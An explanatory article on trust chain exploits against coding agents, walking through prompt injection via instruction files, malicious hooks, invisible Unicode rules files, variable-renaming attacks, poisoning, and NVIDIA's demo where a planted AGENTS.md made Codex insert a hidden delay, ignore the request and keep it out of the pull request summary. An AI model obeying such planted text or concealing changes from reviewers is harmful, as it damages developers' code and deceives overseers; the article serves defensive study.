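# Trust chain exploits in agentic software development pipelines

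## What is a trust chain in AI-assisted software development?

A trust chain is a sequence of components, or links, in which each accepts the previous one's output without rechecking it. Software has long depended on such chains. A developer installs a package without reading its code, a build server compiles whatever the repository holds, and customers install the resulting update. An attacker who controls one link can sometimes do damage several links later, in a system where the attacker never had an account or password.

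Coding agents make these chains longer. A coding agent is a language model in a program that lets it read files, edit code and run commands over many steps. Examples include Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini CLI and Cursor. The agent reads much material that its user did not write, and it usually acts with the user's permissions. A package's documentation or a settings file in a copied repository can therefore affect a team's code, its machines and the software it publishes.

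### From request to release

Suppose a developer who maintains a small JavaScript library asks a coding agent to fix a bug in how the library reads dates. By the time the developer types the request, the agent's program has already loaded several things from the project folder.

Instruction files are text files, with names such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, that an agent loads as guidance for a project. They typically explain how to run the tests or how the team names its variables. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code loads its instruction files from the current folder and every folder above it. A file can import others, which can import more, to a depth of four.

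The program also reads settings that may define hooks, which are commands that run at a set event, such as the start of a session. Other settings list MCP servers, programs that offer tools or data to an agent through a shared standard called the Model Context Protocol. An MCP server might give the agent access to an issue tracker or a database. Anthropic notes that a team can check a project's server list into the repository, so that everyone who copies the repository gets the list. The developer may also have added skills, which are folders of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent uses for a particular task. A plugin is an installable bundle of skills, hooks or MCP server settings.

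Now the agent starts on the bug. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this process for OpenAI's agent. The program combines its own instructions, the project's guidance and the developer's request into a prompt and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final message to the user, which ends the cycle, or a request for a tool call, such as reading a file or running a command. The program carries out the tool call, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again. A single request can lead to hundreds of tool calls, and each one adds to the model's context, which is all the text it receives when it decides what to do next.

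Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* gives a typical order of events for a request to fix failing tests: run the tests, read the errors, search for the relevant files, read them, edit them, and run the tests again. Fixing the date bug would follow much the same order. Each result helps determine the next action, which matters for security because a misleading error message or code comment early in the session can affect everything after it.

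The agent may decide that the library needs a different package for handling dates and install one. That package is a dependency, outside code that a project installs, usually from a registry. A registry is a public catalogue of packages, such as npm for JavaScript or PyPI for Python. Some packages carry an install script, which is code that runs on the machine during installation. *Concepts for Securing Agentic AI Coding and the Terok Environment* (Vyskočil, Pöschel and Knüpfer, 2026) describes an agent's ability to install dependencies without asking as both one of its main benefits and a risk.

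The tests pass, and the developer accepts the change. When the change reaches the shared repository, it starts a continuous integration (CI) workflow, an automated job that tests, builds or publishes software in response to events in a repository. This workflow builds the library and uploads a new version to npm, using a credential that lets it publish under the project's name. Other projects then install the new version, sometimes through their own coding agents.

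| Link | Who can usually change it | How it takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction file | Anyone whose change reaches the repository | As text in the context |
| Source code, issue reports, error messages | Contributors; for issue reports, often any stranger | As text in the context |
| Hook in project settings | Anyone whose change reaches the repository | As a command on the machine |
| MCP server | Its publisher or operator | As a running program whose descriptions and results enter the context |
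| Skill or plugin | Its publisher | As text, and often as commands too |
| Dependency | Its maintainers, or a thief with their credentials | As code, and as text when the agent reads its documentation |
| CI workflow | Anyone whose change reaches the workflow file | As commands, often with publishing credentials |

### Why a model can take data for an instruction

Prompt injection occurs when a model, against its user's wishes, follows instructions that someone planted in text it reads. The attacker only has to write something the agent will later read, and needs no access to the agent itself.

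The name "prompt injection" recalls SQL injection, an attack in which someone types database commands into a field on a web page and the database executes them. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that the resemblance misleads people. He points out that programmers can fix the underlying cause of SQL injection, because databases distinguish commands from stored values and a properly built query keeps them apart whatever a visitor types. A language model receives instructions and data as one sequence of tokens (the word fragments in which models process text) and predicts the next token, with no built-in division between the two. In his example, a job candidate hides a sentence in a CV, and the model scoring the CV treats that sentence as an instruction. A coding agent can treat a comment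 in a source file the same way.

Agent developers label the text they send to the model. Bolin explains that each item in Codex's initial prompt has a role (system, developer, user or assistant, in descending order of priority) that indicates how much weight the model should give it. But the labels are part of the same stream as the rest of the text, so the model must be trained to respect them. They also don't separate the user's words from the repository's. Anthropic states that Claude Code delivers the contents of CLAUDE.md to the model as a user message. In Codex, according to ByteByteGo's *How OpenAI Codex Works*, the contents of AGENTS.md appear in the prompt above the developer's request. If a stranger gets a sentence into one of these files, the model receives it through a channel meant for guidance.

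David C argues from how models work that prompt injection may never be fully preventable in the way that SQL injection is. Training a model to favour its real instructions, or marking outside text as data, can still make an attack less likely to succeed. How much these defences help has to be measured by experiment and will differ between models.

### Text that influences and configuration that runs

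Some files in a repository take effect only if the model acts on them, while others run regardless of what the model does. The two kinds are often in neighbouring folders, and a reviewer may skim past both, assuming they are unimportant tooling files.

Instruction files count as text. Anthropic describes them as "context, not enforced configuration", and warns that the model tries to follow them but isn't guaranteed to. Anthropic recommends hooks for anything that must happen every time. Hooks are a form of executable configuration, which means a settings file that can make an editor, agent or package manager run a command. Command hooks run with the user's full permissions, according to Anthropic's reference page. The reliability that makes hooks useful to a team makes them just as useful to an attacker, who no longer has to get the model to follow an instruction.

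An attack on real repositories used both. The Miasma worm, malware that spread through public code, affected 121 repositories by the count of SafeDep, a company that sells tools for detecting malicious packages. SafeDep's *Config Files That Run Code* examines one of the malicious commits, in which five of the six files served only to launch the sixth, a program that stole credentials. Hooks for Claude Code and Gemini CLI ran the program at the start of a session. An editor task ran it when someone opened the folder, and an altered test command could also start it. Only the remaining file, a rules file for Cursor, depended on a language model's judgement. It described the program in plain prose as a necessary setup step and relied on the agent to run it.

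A defence against one route may do nothing about the other. Even if a model never fell for planted text, a malicious hook would still run, because the model plays no part in running it. Reviewing settings as carefully as code helps against malicious hooks, as does blocking hooks until someone has decided to trust the folder. Claude Code blocks hooks this way in interactive sessions, but Anthropic warns that non-interactive sessions, the kind that scripts start, treat the folder as trusted from the outset. SafeDep found no comparable check in the package managers it examined.

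A trust prompt offers little protection against text that the agent reads later in the documentation of a new dependency. For that case, David C recommends fixed limits, outside the model, on what the system can do after it has read something hostile. The line between programs and text is clear for most files, but skills and plugins can be both, and an instruction file comes close to being a program when an agent with command-line access follows it.

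### What counts as a trust chain exploit

In a trust chain exploit, an attacker controls one link, the next link accepts that link's output, and the harm appears somewhere the attacker had no direct access.

In the date bug example, an attacker might control the new package's documentation and plant an instruction in it. The agent reads the instruction and follows it, damaging the developer's library, to which the attacker could never have committed a line. If the agent ignores the instruction, the second feature is missing and the attempt has failed. An agent that deletes files by mistake harms its user, but this is not a trust chain exploit because there is no attacker. A criminal who asks an agent to write malware has not exploited a trust chain either, since nobody else's link is involved.

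Under this definition, every step may look proper. The agent had permission to read the documentation and edit the code, and the workflow had permission to publish. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026), which reviewed 116 papers, argues that in agent systems generally, authorised actions can cause harm in combination even when none is harmful alone, and a defence at one component can miss an attack that passes through another. The survey also offers a proof that a control at one layer of an agent system cannot detect an attack confined to a different layer. Real attacks often cross several layers, so a control at one layer may still detect them, but the proof is a reason not to rely on a single scanner or a single approval step.

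Exploits of this kind lead to one of three outcomes, and a single campaign can produce more than one.

**Altered generated code** is code the agent writes into the project that the developer did not ask for, such as a weakened security check or a call to an attacker's package. It may do no harm until someone runs the software, perhaps months later. NVIDIA demonstrated in a laboratory that a compromised library could redirect the agent that used it.

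A hook, an install script or a command from a misled agent runs immediately on the developer's machine. Attackers tend to look for credentials there, as the Miasma program did, because a developer's machine often stores keys to source code, cloud services and registries.

In **a corrupted release**, the project's own publishing system sends out a version that contains the attacker's changes, and users install it because it comes from the usual place. One example is the Cline incident, in which a stranger's message made such a release possible. *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns* (Coker, 2026) describes other attacks of this kind. Google's threat analysts found that a criminal group's malware extracted credentials from the memory of machines running CI workflows on GitHub, which let the group publish compromised packages that passed automated trust checks.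 The same malware planted or altered files in the project folders of AI coding assistants, where they were hard to tell from ordinary clutter.

### What an agent adds to an old kind of attack

Trust chain exploits predate language models. In an attack that came to light in December 2020, intruders got into the build system of SolarWinds, a US maker of network-management software, and slipped a backdoor into its product Orion. The company signed the updates as usual, and thousands of customers, including US government agencies, installed them. The attack had all three features: the intruders controlled the build system; the signing process and the customers accepted what it produced; and the harm fell on networks that the intruders had not yet entered.

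But every link in that chain passed on working code. Compilers ignore comments, and build servers don't act on a project's documentation. A coding agent can act on such text, so a file that was harmless to older tools can start an attack, and whoever writes it may not need to know how to program. Vyskočil and colleagues describe supply chain attacks as an old risk that agents make worse, partly because an agent may write malicious code and run it almost immediately. Coker reports that Google's analysts think the faster pace of AI-assisted work has likely reduced scrutiny of third-party packages.

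The agent also adds its permissions to the trust chain. Anthropic says Claude Code can run any command that the developer could run. Vyskočil and colleagues observe that, on a personal laptop, this access extends to secrets and login details unrelated to the task. David C relays a rule from an online exchange between two developers that when a model processes material from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. But an agent on a laptop ordinarily keeps the developer's privileges while reading a stranger's text.

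The obvious check is to ask the developer to approve each command. Vyskočil and colleagues accept that this works while the developer pays attention, but they expect most people to eventually give in and allow everything. In interactive terminal sessions, Claude Code's current default is to leave most approvals to a second model, a classifier that blocks actions it classifies as unsafe. The developer has to answer fewer questions, but the chain gains another component whose output the rest of the chain accepts.

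An agent also doesn't need full access to the machine it runs on. Anthropic offers a sandbox that restricts which files and network addresses its agent's commands can reach. In the cloud sessions Anthropic hosts, the developer's GitHub credentials never enter the virtual machine where the agent works. Such limits cover only what their designers included. Bolin notes that Codex's sandbox applies to the command-line tool that Codex itself provides, while tools from MCP servers are responsible for enforcing their own restrictions.

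## How does planted text change the code an agent writes?

Sandboxes and approval prompts limit what an agent can do to a machine, but they have little effect on the code it writes, because writing code is its assigned job. If planted text leads the agent to leave out a check on user input, the agent stays within its permissions, and the developer sees a new feature that passes its tests.

Researchers have found several places to plant text, including instruction files, code comments, documentation and an agent's stored memory. One attack works by renaming variables, without any instruction. It is less clear how well these attacks work on current agents. Many of the high success rates in this field count commands that an agent ran rather than insecure code that it wrote. *Security Impact of Coding Agent's Memory Files* (Santos de Moura, Güler and Noller, 2026) tested the code itself and found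 no effect distinguishable from chance.

### From a project file to the model's context

The simplest way for an attacker to get a few lines into a project's AGENTS.md is to propose a change to the file, perhaps among other documentation edits, and wait for a maintainer to accept it. Santos de Moura and colleagues list other routes, such as a project template, an insider or a stolen account. A compromised library can also write the file itself, as NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* demonstrates.

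The next time a developer starts an agent in that folder, the agent loads the attacker's lines into its context with the rest of the file, and they are part of the model's input when it writes the requested code. The same thing happens in every later session and for every colleague who has downloaded the change.

Planted text in an ordinary file can change the agent's code only if the agent opens the file and the model then acts on a sentence it received as a tool result. *Beyond the Payload* (2026), which tested planted text in repositories, separately measures how likely the agent is to read the file and how often the attack succeeds once it has. An instruction file is read automatically, and the model is more likely to act on it because the agent's program presents it as guidance for the project. A sentence about how to write database queries might look out of place in a log file, but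 instruction files are meant to contain that kind of guidance.

NVIDIA describes this trust as a deliberate part of the design. Prompt Security, a company that studies the risks of AI tools, points out that the AGENTS.md specification has no security model. It doesn't separate documentation from privileged instructions, and it has no guidance for programs that load the file from an untrusted source. Anthropic warns that the model can still ignore what it reads, so a planted line makes an attack more likely to succeed but doesn't guarantee it.

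Copying spreads the instruction file further. A fork is a complete copy of a repository under another account, and a template is a starter project that developers copy to begin a new one. Both include the instruction file. If the original maintainers delete the planted text, it stays in the copies until their owners delete it too. Developers also share instruction files separately from repositories. For their experiments in *Your AI, My Shell*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) took files from a public collection for Cursor that had more than 33,000 stars, GitHub's form of bookmark, and 2,800 forks at the time.

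### The Rules File Backdoor and invisible text

In March 2025 the security company Pillar Security published a laboratory demonstration it called the Rules File Backdoor. *New Vulnerability in GitHub Copilot and Cursor* (Karliner, 2025) describes an instruction file for Cursor that seemed to contain harmless advice on writing web pages. The file also held instructions in invisible Unicode characters, such as zero-width joiners, which affect how neighbouring characters combine, and marks that set the direction of the text. A person who opens the file sees only the advice, while the model can receive all of it.

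The researchers then asked Cursor's agent for a simple web page. The page loaded a script from a site the attacker controlled. The script would run in every visitor's browser, and the attacker could replace it at any time. The agent did not mention the script in its reply to the developer because the hidden text included an instruction not to mention it. Pillar also recorded the attack working in GitHub Copilot. Karliner does not report the number of attempts for either product, so the demonstration shows that the attack was possible but not how often it worked.

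Pillar reported the problem to Cursor on 26 February 2025. Cursor replied on 6 March that the risk was the user's responsibility, and it kept that position on 8 March after seeing more detail. GitHub answered on 12 March that users are responsible for reviewing and accepting Copilot's suggestions. But users can only review what they can see, and Karliner found that the hidden characters were also invisible on the GitHub page where maintainers approve changes. On 1 May GitHub added a warning to its website for files that contain hidden Unicode text. The warning helps people who read the file there, but it doesn't address planted instructions in plain, visible English.

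Invisible text also fails as an attack if the model can't make sense of it. Graves (2026) tested this in *Reverse CAPTCHA* on five models from OpenAI and Anthropic, the newest being GPT-5.2. Each test contained a trivia question with a visible correct answer and a hidden instruction to give a different one. Graves hid the instruction in two ways and graded 8,308 responses.

Without tools or any hint about the hidden text, the models followed it in at most 1.1% of cases. When they could run code but still had no hint, they followed it in 0% to 11% of cases. When the prompt also explained how to decode the characters, the rate reached 98% to 100% for the most susceptible combinations. The two companies' models tended to follow different encodings, so an attacker might need to know which model the victim uses.

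A coding agent can nearly always run code, which puts it closer to the risky end of Graves's tests than a plain chatbot. But an attacker who controls only a document usually can't add decoding instructions elsewhere in the prompt, and a visible explanation in the document might alert a reader. The tests also used trivia, not programming tasks. They suggest that hidden text is an unreliable attack, which is compatible with Pillar's success in two products. Removing the characters before the model sees them is more dependable than training the model to ignore them. However, Graves warns that a crude filter would damage emoji and some Indian scripts, which use zero-width characters legitimately.

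### What the AIShellJack study counted

Liu and colleagues studied a different kind of harm and, unlike Pillar, measured it. Their system, AIShellJack, tested how often planted text in an instruction file could make an agent run an attacker's commands. They wrote 314 planted instructions, based on an open-source library of security tests. The instructions covered 70 techniques from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. The tasks ranged from listing the files on a machine to searching for passwords and creating new user accounts.

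For each test, the system opened a real open-source project, added an instruction file with one planted instruction, and asked the agent to refactor the code (reorganise it without changing what it does). The researchers turned on automatic approval, so the agent could run commands without asking. They ran each test once, with a three-minute limit. The attack succeeded in 66.9% to 84.1% of tests, depending on the project, when Cursor was set to select the model automatically. The researchers compared products on a single TypeScript project, where the rate ranged from 83.4% for Cursor with the same setting to 41.1% for GitHub Copilot with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

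In these figures, an attack succeeds if the agent runs a command that matches the planted instruction's purpose, whether or not the command achieves anything. An automated check compared the expected and actual commands and accepted fairly loose matches. Liu and colleagues reviewed 339 of the 2,826 results by hand and agreed with the automated check in 99.1% of them. They also found that 89.6% of the successful attacks carried out the whole malicious action, so the headline rates slightly overstate how many attacks were completed.

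In one variation, the researchers changed the planted text so that the agent would write the commands into the project's main program instead of running them in the terminal. The agent produced a file containing the planted material in 277 of 314 tests (88%). These commands run when a developer starts the program, so approval prompts on the agent's terminal commands may never cover them. This is probably the study's clearest evidence that planted text can change a program's source code. However, the changes would have been obvious to a developer who read the main file, because the system commands had no connection to the project.

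The wording of the planted text mattered more than the wording of the developer's request. In a smaller test of 20 instructions, different requests led to between 15 and 19 successes, while two weaker ways of presenting the same instructions led to zero successes and one success. This suggests that the agents had some resistance to unexplained commands, and that the text in the main experiment overcame it. A follow-up article, *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell* (2026), argues from the results across languages, tools and models that a basic flaw in the agents' design is the cause. That may be right, but the attack succeeded twice as often in one product as in another, so the choice of product and model could still matter a good deal.

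These tests used products and models from mid-2025. *Beyond the Payload* tested newer ones and found that, unlike in the earlier tests, the developer's request made a consistent difference. Across four combinations of agent and model, attacks succeeded most often and users got the fewest warnings when the developer asked the agent to run the project's tests. A developer who asks for a test run probably expects a brief report of passes and failures, and may be less likely to look for anything else. Codex with GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 was the most vulnerable, and Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 was the most resistant.

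### An instruction file in a customer's Downloads folder

Forever Security, a company that monitors coding agents, blocked a customer's agent from installing a malicious npm package called function-color. The agent was working in the customer's Downloads folder, where an AGENTS.md file contained an instruction to install the package. Forever published its findings on 22 October 2026, according to Mynavi News' *CodexとClaude Codeに攻撃の恐れ、悪意ある指示ファイルで不正コード実行* (2026).

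Nobody knows how the file got there, but TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware* reports that the researchers assume a browser saved it from a website. Websites can often save a file to that folder without asking, and operating systems that warn about downloaded programs don't warn about plain text. About half of Forever's customers run a coding agent in that folder at least sometimes, and Clubic's *Codex et Claude Code peuvent être piégés par un fichier* reports that Claude Code had started there more than 1,300 times.

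Forever then reproduced the attack in its own tests. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* describes two experiments. In the first, the researchers opened Codex in a folder with the attacker's file and gave it an unrelated task. Before starting the task, Codex changed its own settings and installed the package that the file named. By the researchers' count, it ran the planted program in more than 90% of attempts. Most attempts used a harmless program that opened a calculator in place of the malware, and the researchers ran the real package once, in an isolated virtual machine. The altered settings applied to the whole computer, so later Codex sessions in other projects would also run the attacker's command. The file's length seems to have helped the attack, since Codex refused a short request to install the package but followed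 the file, which held 13 KB of dull engineering guidance.

The researchers wrote their own CLAUDE.md file for the second experiment because Claude Code was harder to fool. About half the time, this file led the agent to change a setting so that its requests went to the researchers' server instead of Anthropic's. The requests carried the user's login token, which the researchers could use to take over the account.

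The two rates come from different tests, so they don't show that Codex is nearly twice as vulnerable as Claude Code. A criminal wrote one file and researchers wrote the other, and the files asked for different things. The Codex figure counts how often a planted program ran, while the Claude Code figure, as Help Net Security describes it, counts how often settings were changed. Mynavi News instead applies the 50% to the handling of remote code, and Clubic applies it to completion of the entire attack. Help Net Security also reports that the researchers ran code through Claude Code within the same session in about a fifth of tests. That may be the closest equivalent to the Codex result, but it still involves a different file and method. Help Net Security doesn't give the number of attempts for any of these rates.

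Forever's researchers argue that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch, since an agent that follows the instruction file in its folder is doing what its makers intended. Codex requires the user to have trusted the folder, but Downloads meets that condition once the user has worked there. The case is good evidence that attackers write instruction files for coding agents, but this attacker wanted access to the machine, and the file did not tell Codex to write bad code.

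### Does a planted file make the code less secure?

Santos de Moura and colleagues tested how planted text changes an agent's code, using 12 types of security weakness, such as reading past the end of a block of memory. For each type, they wrote two instruction files that presented removing safety checks as good engineering practice, one worded as a recommendation and the other as a demand. Neither file mentioned security or attacks, so a filter that looks for suspicious words would probably miss them.

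The researchers gave each agent 36 tasks from real C and C++ projects, once with no instruction file and once with each version of the planted one. They tested Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5, and OpenCode, an open-source agent, with two Chinese models, Qwen 3.8 27B and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. In each task, the agent had to fill in a missing piece of code. The researchers counted the result as secure if it compiled and did not crash on an input known to crash the original program. Separate tests checked whether the code worked.

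The planted files changed the share of secure results by between −8 and +6 percentage points, and four of the six changes were improvements. The researchers also compared 204 pairs of results, with one result in each pair written with a planted file and the other without, and found that security differed in 30 pairs. The version written without the file was the secure one in 15 of those 30. If the files had steered the agents towards insecure code, that number should have been larger.

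This is only partly reassuring, because the researchers ran each task just once under each condition, and they calculate that a change of fewer than six tasks could be due to chance. Six of the 36 tasks is about 17 percentage points, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. But the conditions favoured the attacker in one respect, because the planted file was the only instruction file in the project. A real project might have other guidance that contradicts it.

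Planted files worked well in AIShellJack but poorly in the study by Santos de Moura and colleagues. The later study's models were more than a year newer, which may have helped them resist, but the tasks were also very different. Liu and colleagues asked for a specific action and checked whether the agent took it, whereas Santos de Moura and colleagues asked for a general habit and checked whether one particular weakness appeared. A model can follow advice to write fewer checks and still keep the one that prevents that weakness, or omit it without any such advice. Nobody has yet run both kinds of test on the same agents, so it's unknown how much each difference contributed.

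The agents also differed in what they told the user. Claude Code named the instruction file in about two thirds of its final messages. In one case it explained that it had followed an instruction in CLAUDE.md not to add extra checks, and warned that a malformed input could still cause a fault. A developer who read that message would have known why the code was insecure. In Pillar's demonstration, the hidden text included an instruction to stay silent, which may partly explain the contrast.

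OpenCode rarely named the file in its final messages, although the models often did in their reasoning. In a third of its sessions, DeepSeek's reasoning described the more forceful file as an attack. The two models identified an attack in 18 sessions in total, but the final message to the developer named the file in only four of those. Suspecting an attack did not reliably protect the code either. In one session, DeepSeek decided to disregard the file as adversarial but still wrote insecure code for a task it had completed securely without the file. Since these were single runs, this may have been an ordinary mistake.

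### Comments, documentation and stored memory

Planted text can also reach the model later in a session, for instance in a code comment. In NVIDIA's laboratory demonstration, comments helped keep an unwanted change out of the agent's summary of its own work. Issue reports can carry planted text too. Daniel Vaughan's *IssueTrojanBench* (2026) describes a benchmark from Concordia University with 696 variants of malicious issue text for two real Python projects. Vaughan's headline gives a success rate of 79% for attacks that targeted AGENTS.md. If that figure holds up, text from a single issue could become an instruction that the agent reads in every session.

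Documentation can lead agents to install unsafe code even when its author meant no harm. TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* reports on a study of llms.txt files, which websites publish to help AI systems read their contents. The researchers looked at 6,214 domains and found 120 whose files pointed to unregistered packages or web addresses. They registered some of the names and put harmless packages there. Within an hour, a machine at a Fortune 500 company had installed one, and a few dozen other installations followed. The agents had followed outdated or mistaken documentation, and a criminal could have registered the same names first.

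Attackers can also poison the examples a model uses. Some code generators search a store of sample code and add the closest matches to the prompt. Santos de Moura and colleagues cite Lin and colleagues, who placed vulnerable examples in such a store, and Chen and colleagues, who planted insecure coding preferences in the long-term memory of chat assistants. According to their summary of the evidence, poisoned context or memory increases the rate of vulnerable code. Such memory can be harder to inspect than an instruction file, because it may persist across a user's projects and never appear in a repository for a colleague to review.

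An agent that modifies itself could also preserve the damage in its own tools. *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (2026) reports a laboratory experiment in which agents improved their tools after practising on benchmark tasks, some of which the researchers had poisoned. For two vulnerabilities, a disabled certificate check and a backdoor, both models tested built the flaw into a tool that would write future code. Most of the other attempts failed. In some, the model wrote vulnerable code even on clean tasks, so the poison added nothing. In others, it proposed a safe version of the tool.

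### Changing the output without giving an instruction

Prompt injection depends on a model following an instruction, but *XOXO* (Štorek, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) showed that an attacker can affect generated code without one. Coding assistants automatically gather nearby code and send it to the model with the developer's request. The researchers examined seven major assistants. All of them did this, and none let the developer view, limit or log what it gathered. An attacker who can edit the shared code can therefore influence the model's output by changing details that don't affect how the program runs, such as a variable's name.

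In their demonstration against GitHub Copilot, the researchers asked it for a search feature in a Python web application, and it wrote a safe database query. After they shortened the name of one variable, Copilot consistently wrote a query open to SQL injection, even when the variable was in a different file. The researchers told GitHub about the problem and believe it has since fixed this particular attack.

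The researchers search for names with this effect by trying many new names and measuring the model's confidence in its answer each time, using the average log-probability of the words and symbols it produces. Names that reduce confidence tend to reduce it further in combination, so the method keeps adding them until the answer becomes wrong. It works best when the attacker can see the model's probabilities. Anthropic doesn't provide these for Claude, so the researchers tried names on Claude without this guidance.

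One study tested eight models on short Python problems, counting only those that each model had originally solved correctly. On two sets of simple problems, new names led Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 to give faulty answers in 92% and 98% of cases, and GPT 4.1 in 82% and 41%. Getting the models to write working code with a security flaw was harder, with success rates of 40% for Claude and 50% for GPT 4.1. Many of the flaws were omissions, such as a missing check on user input, so a reviewer would see no suspicious code.

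These rates measure how often an extensive search found some harmful set of names, not how often a typical name change is dangerous. For security flaws, the search needed around 4,000 queries or more per attack on the two commercial models. The attacker also needs permission to commit code, and must guess what the victim will ask for and closely reproduce the victim's setup. Few outsiders could do all this, though a malicious employee might. The models are now old, and the main experiments used simulated prompts for single functions instead of full coding agents.

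Even so, the attack matters for defence because the poisoned code contains no instruction to detect or ignore, so a model that separated instructions from data perfectly could still be vulnerable. When Štorek and colleagues trained models on examples of the attack, it still succeeded more than 87% of the time. They suggest recording where each piece of context came from, which would at least let someone trace a bad suggestion afterwards.

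### Poisoned training data

Before coding agents became common, research on such attacks focused on training data. TrojanPuzzle, published in 2023, showed that poisoned files in a model's training data could teach it to suggest insecure code. This kind of attack changes the model itself, so the attacker has to act long before the victim starts work. Planting text in a project is usually easier and can target one team.

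*Poison with Style* (2026) describes a poisoned model that produces vulnerable code in response to a developer's ordinary coding style, so the attacker doesn't need to plant anything in the project. *Kerkoporta* (2026) applies a training attack to two small open models running inside Claude Code, Codex and another agent called Pi. All of its fine-tuning experiments ran on a single graphics processor. The practical danger would be greatest for teams that download a modified model from a source they don't know well.

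### Attacks on real users

None of the research and incident reports discussed here documents a confirmed attack on real users in which planted text altered the code an agent wrote. The known attacks used agents and their settings to run code. Forever's customer had a file that called for a malicious package. Google Cloud describes a supposed coding challenge with a malicious task file that downloaded and ran hidden code when a developer opened the folder. Datadog Security Labs reports that fake recruiters persuaded developers to trust projects with similar files, and that three npm packages installed hooks for Claude Code.

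Attackers may prefer to steal credentials, which they can use immediately, whereas a missing security check has to pass review and reach a running system before anyone can exploit it. But an attack on generated code would also be hard to recognise, because coding assistants write vulnerable code without any help from an attacker, and a deliberate omission can look the same as an accidental one. To confirm an attack, an investigator would have to find the planted text and show that the agent would probably have written something safer without it. Rerunning the task once wouldn't be enough, since about one in seven of Santos de Moura and colleagues' paired results differed in security even though the planted files had no measurable effect overall.

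## How can a compromised library redirect the agent that uses it?

A compromised library can usually write an instruction file itself, because its code runs wherever the project runs. In April 2026, NVIDIA's AI Red Team, which attacks AI products to find weaknesses, published a laboratory demonstration of this against OpenAI's Codex. The demonstration follows the attack from a malicious library to a pull request, a proposed change that maintainers review before accepting it.

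### The experiment

The researchers set up a small Go program that passed the greeting "Hello, World!" through a function from an outside library and printed the result. The function returned the text unchanged. The researchers had also written the library and made it malicious. They then asked Codex to change the greeting to "Hello OpenAI".

Codex worked in a container, an isolated environment in the cloud. In the usual sequence described in OpenAI's *Cloud environments*, Codex copies the repository into the container and runs a setup script, which has internet access so that it can fetch dependencies. The agent then works on the task, by default without internet access. When it finishes, it shows the developer a diff, a line-by-line comparison of the old and new code, which the developer can turn into a pull request.

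NVIDIA left the agent's internet access off, which makes it harder for a malicious library to send out stolen data or fetch more code. This attack didn't need to do either. The altered code left the container in the pull request, which is how Codex normally delivers its work.

### From the library to the code

The project relied on the library to do only what its function was supposed to do. When the program called that function, the library checked for an environment variable (a named setting that programs can read) that indicates Codex is present. If the variable was missing, the library only returned the greeting, so a developer who tried it on an ordinary laptop would have noticed nothing wrong. If the variable was present, the library also wrote an AGENTS.md file. NVIDIA describes this as happening in the build step, but its published code writes the file only when the program calls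 the function, so downloading the library would not have been enough.

NVIDIA recommends scanning packages before use and pinning them to exact versions. Pinning can keep out a malicious update to a library that used to be safe, but this library was malicious from the start. To catch it, someone would have had to read its code, where the file-writing step was visible and had no obvious connection to returning a greeting.

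The container let any program running inside it write to the project folder. A read-only rule for instruction files could have stopped the library, and an alert about the new file could have exposed it. For Codex running on a developer's own computer, OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* lists three folders that stay read-only inside an otherwise writable project, including those for Git's records and Codex's settings, but it does not list AGENTS.md.

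Codex then trusted the file because of its name and location. The file contained instructions to add a five-minute delay at the start of the program, not to mention the delay, and to ignore the developer's request. Codex followed them, so the finished program had the delay but still printed the old greeting. NVIDIA notes that the file was untracked, meaning Git had no record of it. Codex would have rejected the file if it had accepted only instruction files committed to the repository.

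The library's developers had good reason to use a file instead of printing a message. *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (2026) describes a test in which a program's error message recommended installing an unrelated package. Every agent treated the recommendation as suspicious, although the same models followed installation instructions in a project's own files. It may also be hard to get such a file written through prompt injection alone. In *Bad Memory* (2026), Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues tried to make agents put malicious text into their own instruction files, but simple attempts failed. NVIDIA's library avoided both problems because ordinary code wrote the file, without any decision by the model.

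It is less clear how the file reached the model in time. According to OpenAI's *Custom instructions with AGENTS.md*, Codex gathers its instruction files once, at the start of a run. The library may have written its file after that. NVIDIA reports that the agent detected the file and followed it, but doesn't explain whether Codex loaded the file automatically or the agent found it while looking through the folder. Codex may also have worked differently in mid-2025, when NVIDIA did the research. If Codex now loads these files only at the start, a file written during a task would affect that task only if the agent happened to open it.

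Testing the program was the last chance to catch the change inside the container. A test for the new greeting would have failed, and so would any test with a time limit under five minutes. A real attacker would probably choose a change that passes the tests and let the agent complete the requested work.

### The pull request summary

The prompt injection also led Codex to write a second one, a comment beside the delay that told any AI summarising the change to leave the delay out and describe the developer's original request. The summarising model treated the comment as an instruction, and the pull request summary did not mention the delay.

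NVIDIA credits the comment with keeping the delay out of the summary. But the planted AGENTS.md also contained instructions to keep the delay out of the pull request's title and description, and NVIDIA doesn't report a run with only the comment or only the instructions. If the comment works by itself, asking a second model for a fresh summary may not help, even if that model never sees AGENTS.md. Removing comments before the model summarises the code would block this route, but it would also remove some useful explanation. Ordinary software could list the changed lines and newly imported packages for the reviewer, and no comment could make it leave out the delay.

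A misleading summary matters less if the reviewer also reads the diff. The diff contained both the delay and the comment, and most reviewers would be suspicious of a visible request for AI summarisers not to mention a line of code. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* advises users to always review Codex's outputs and work log. NVIDIA plausibly argues that human review alone is unlikely to keep pace as agents write more code, but its demonstration did not include human reviewers, so it can't show how many would have missed the change.

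NVIDIA suggests using security agents to examine pull requests before people do. These agents could be misled, since *When AI Agrees Too Much* (2026) found that misleading text in a pull request can lead AI reviewers to accept code that restores a known vulnerability. Review may also come too late, because some projects run automated checks on a pull request before anyone reads it. NVIDIA warns that an attacker might use such checks to run code in a project's GitHub workflows, but did not demonstrate this.

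### Does the agent add any risk?

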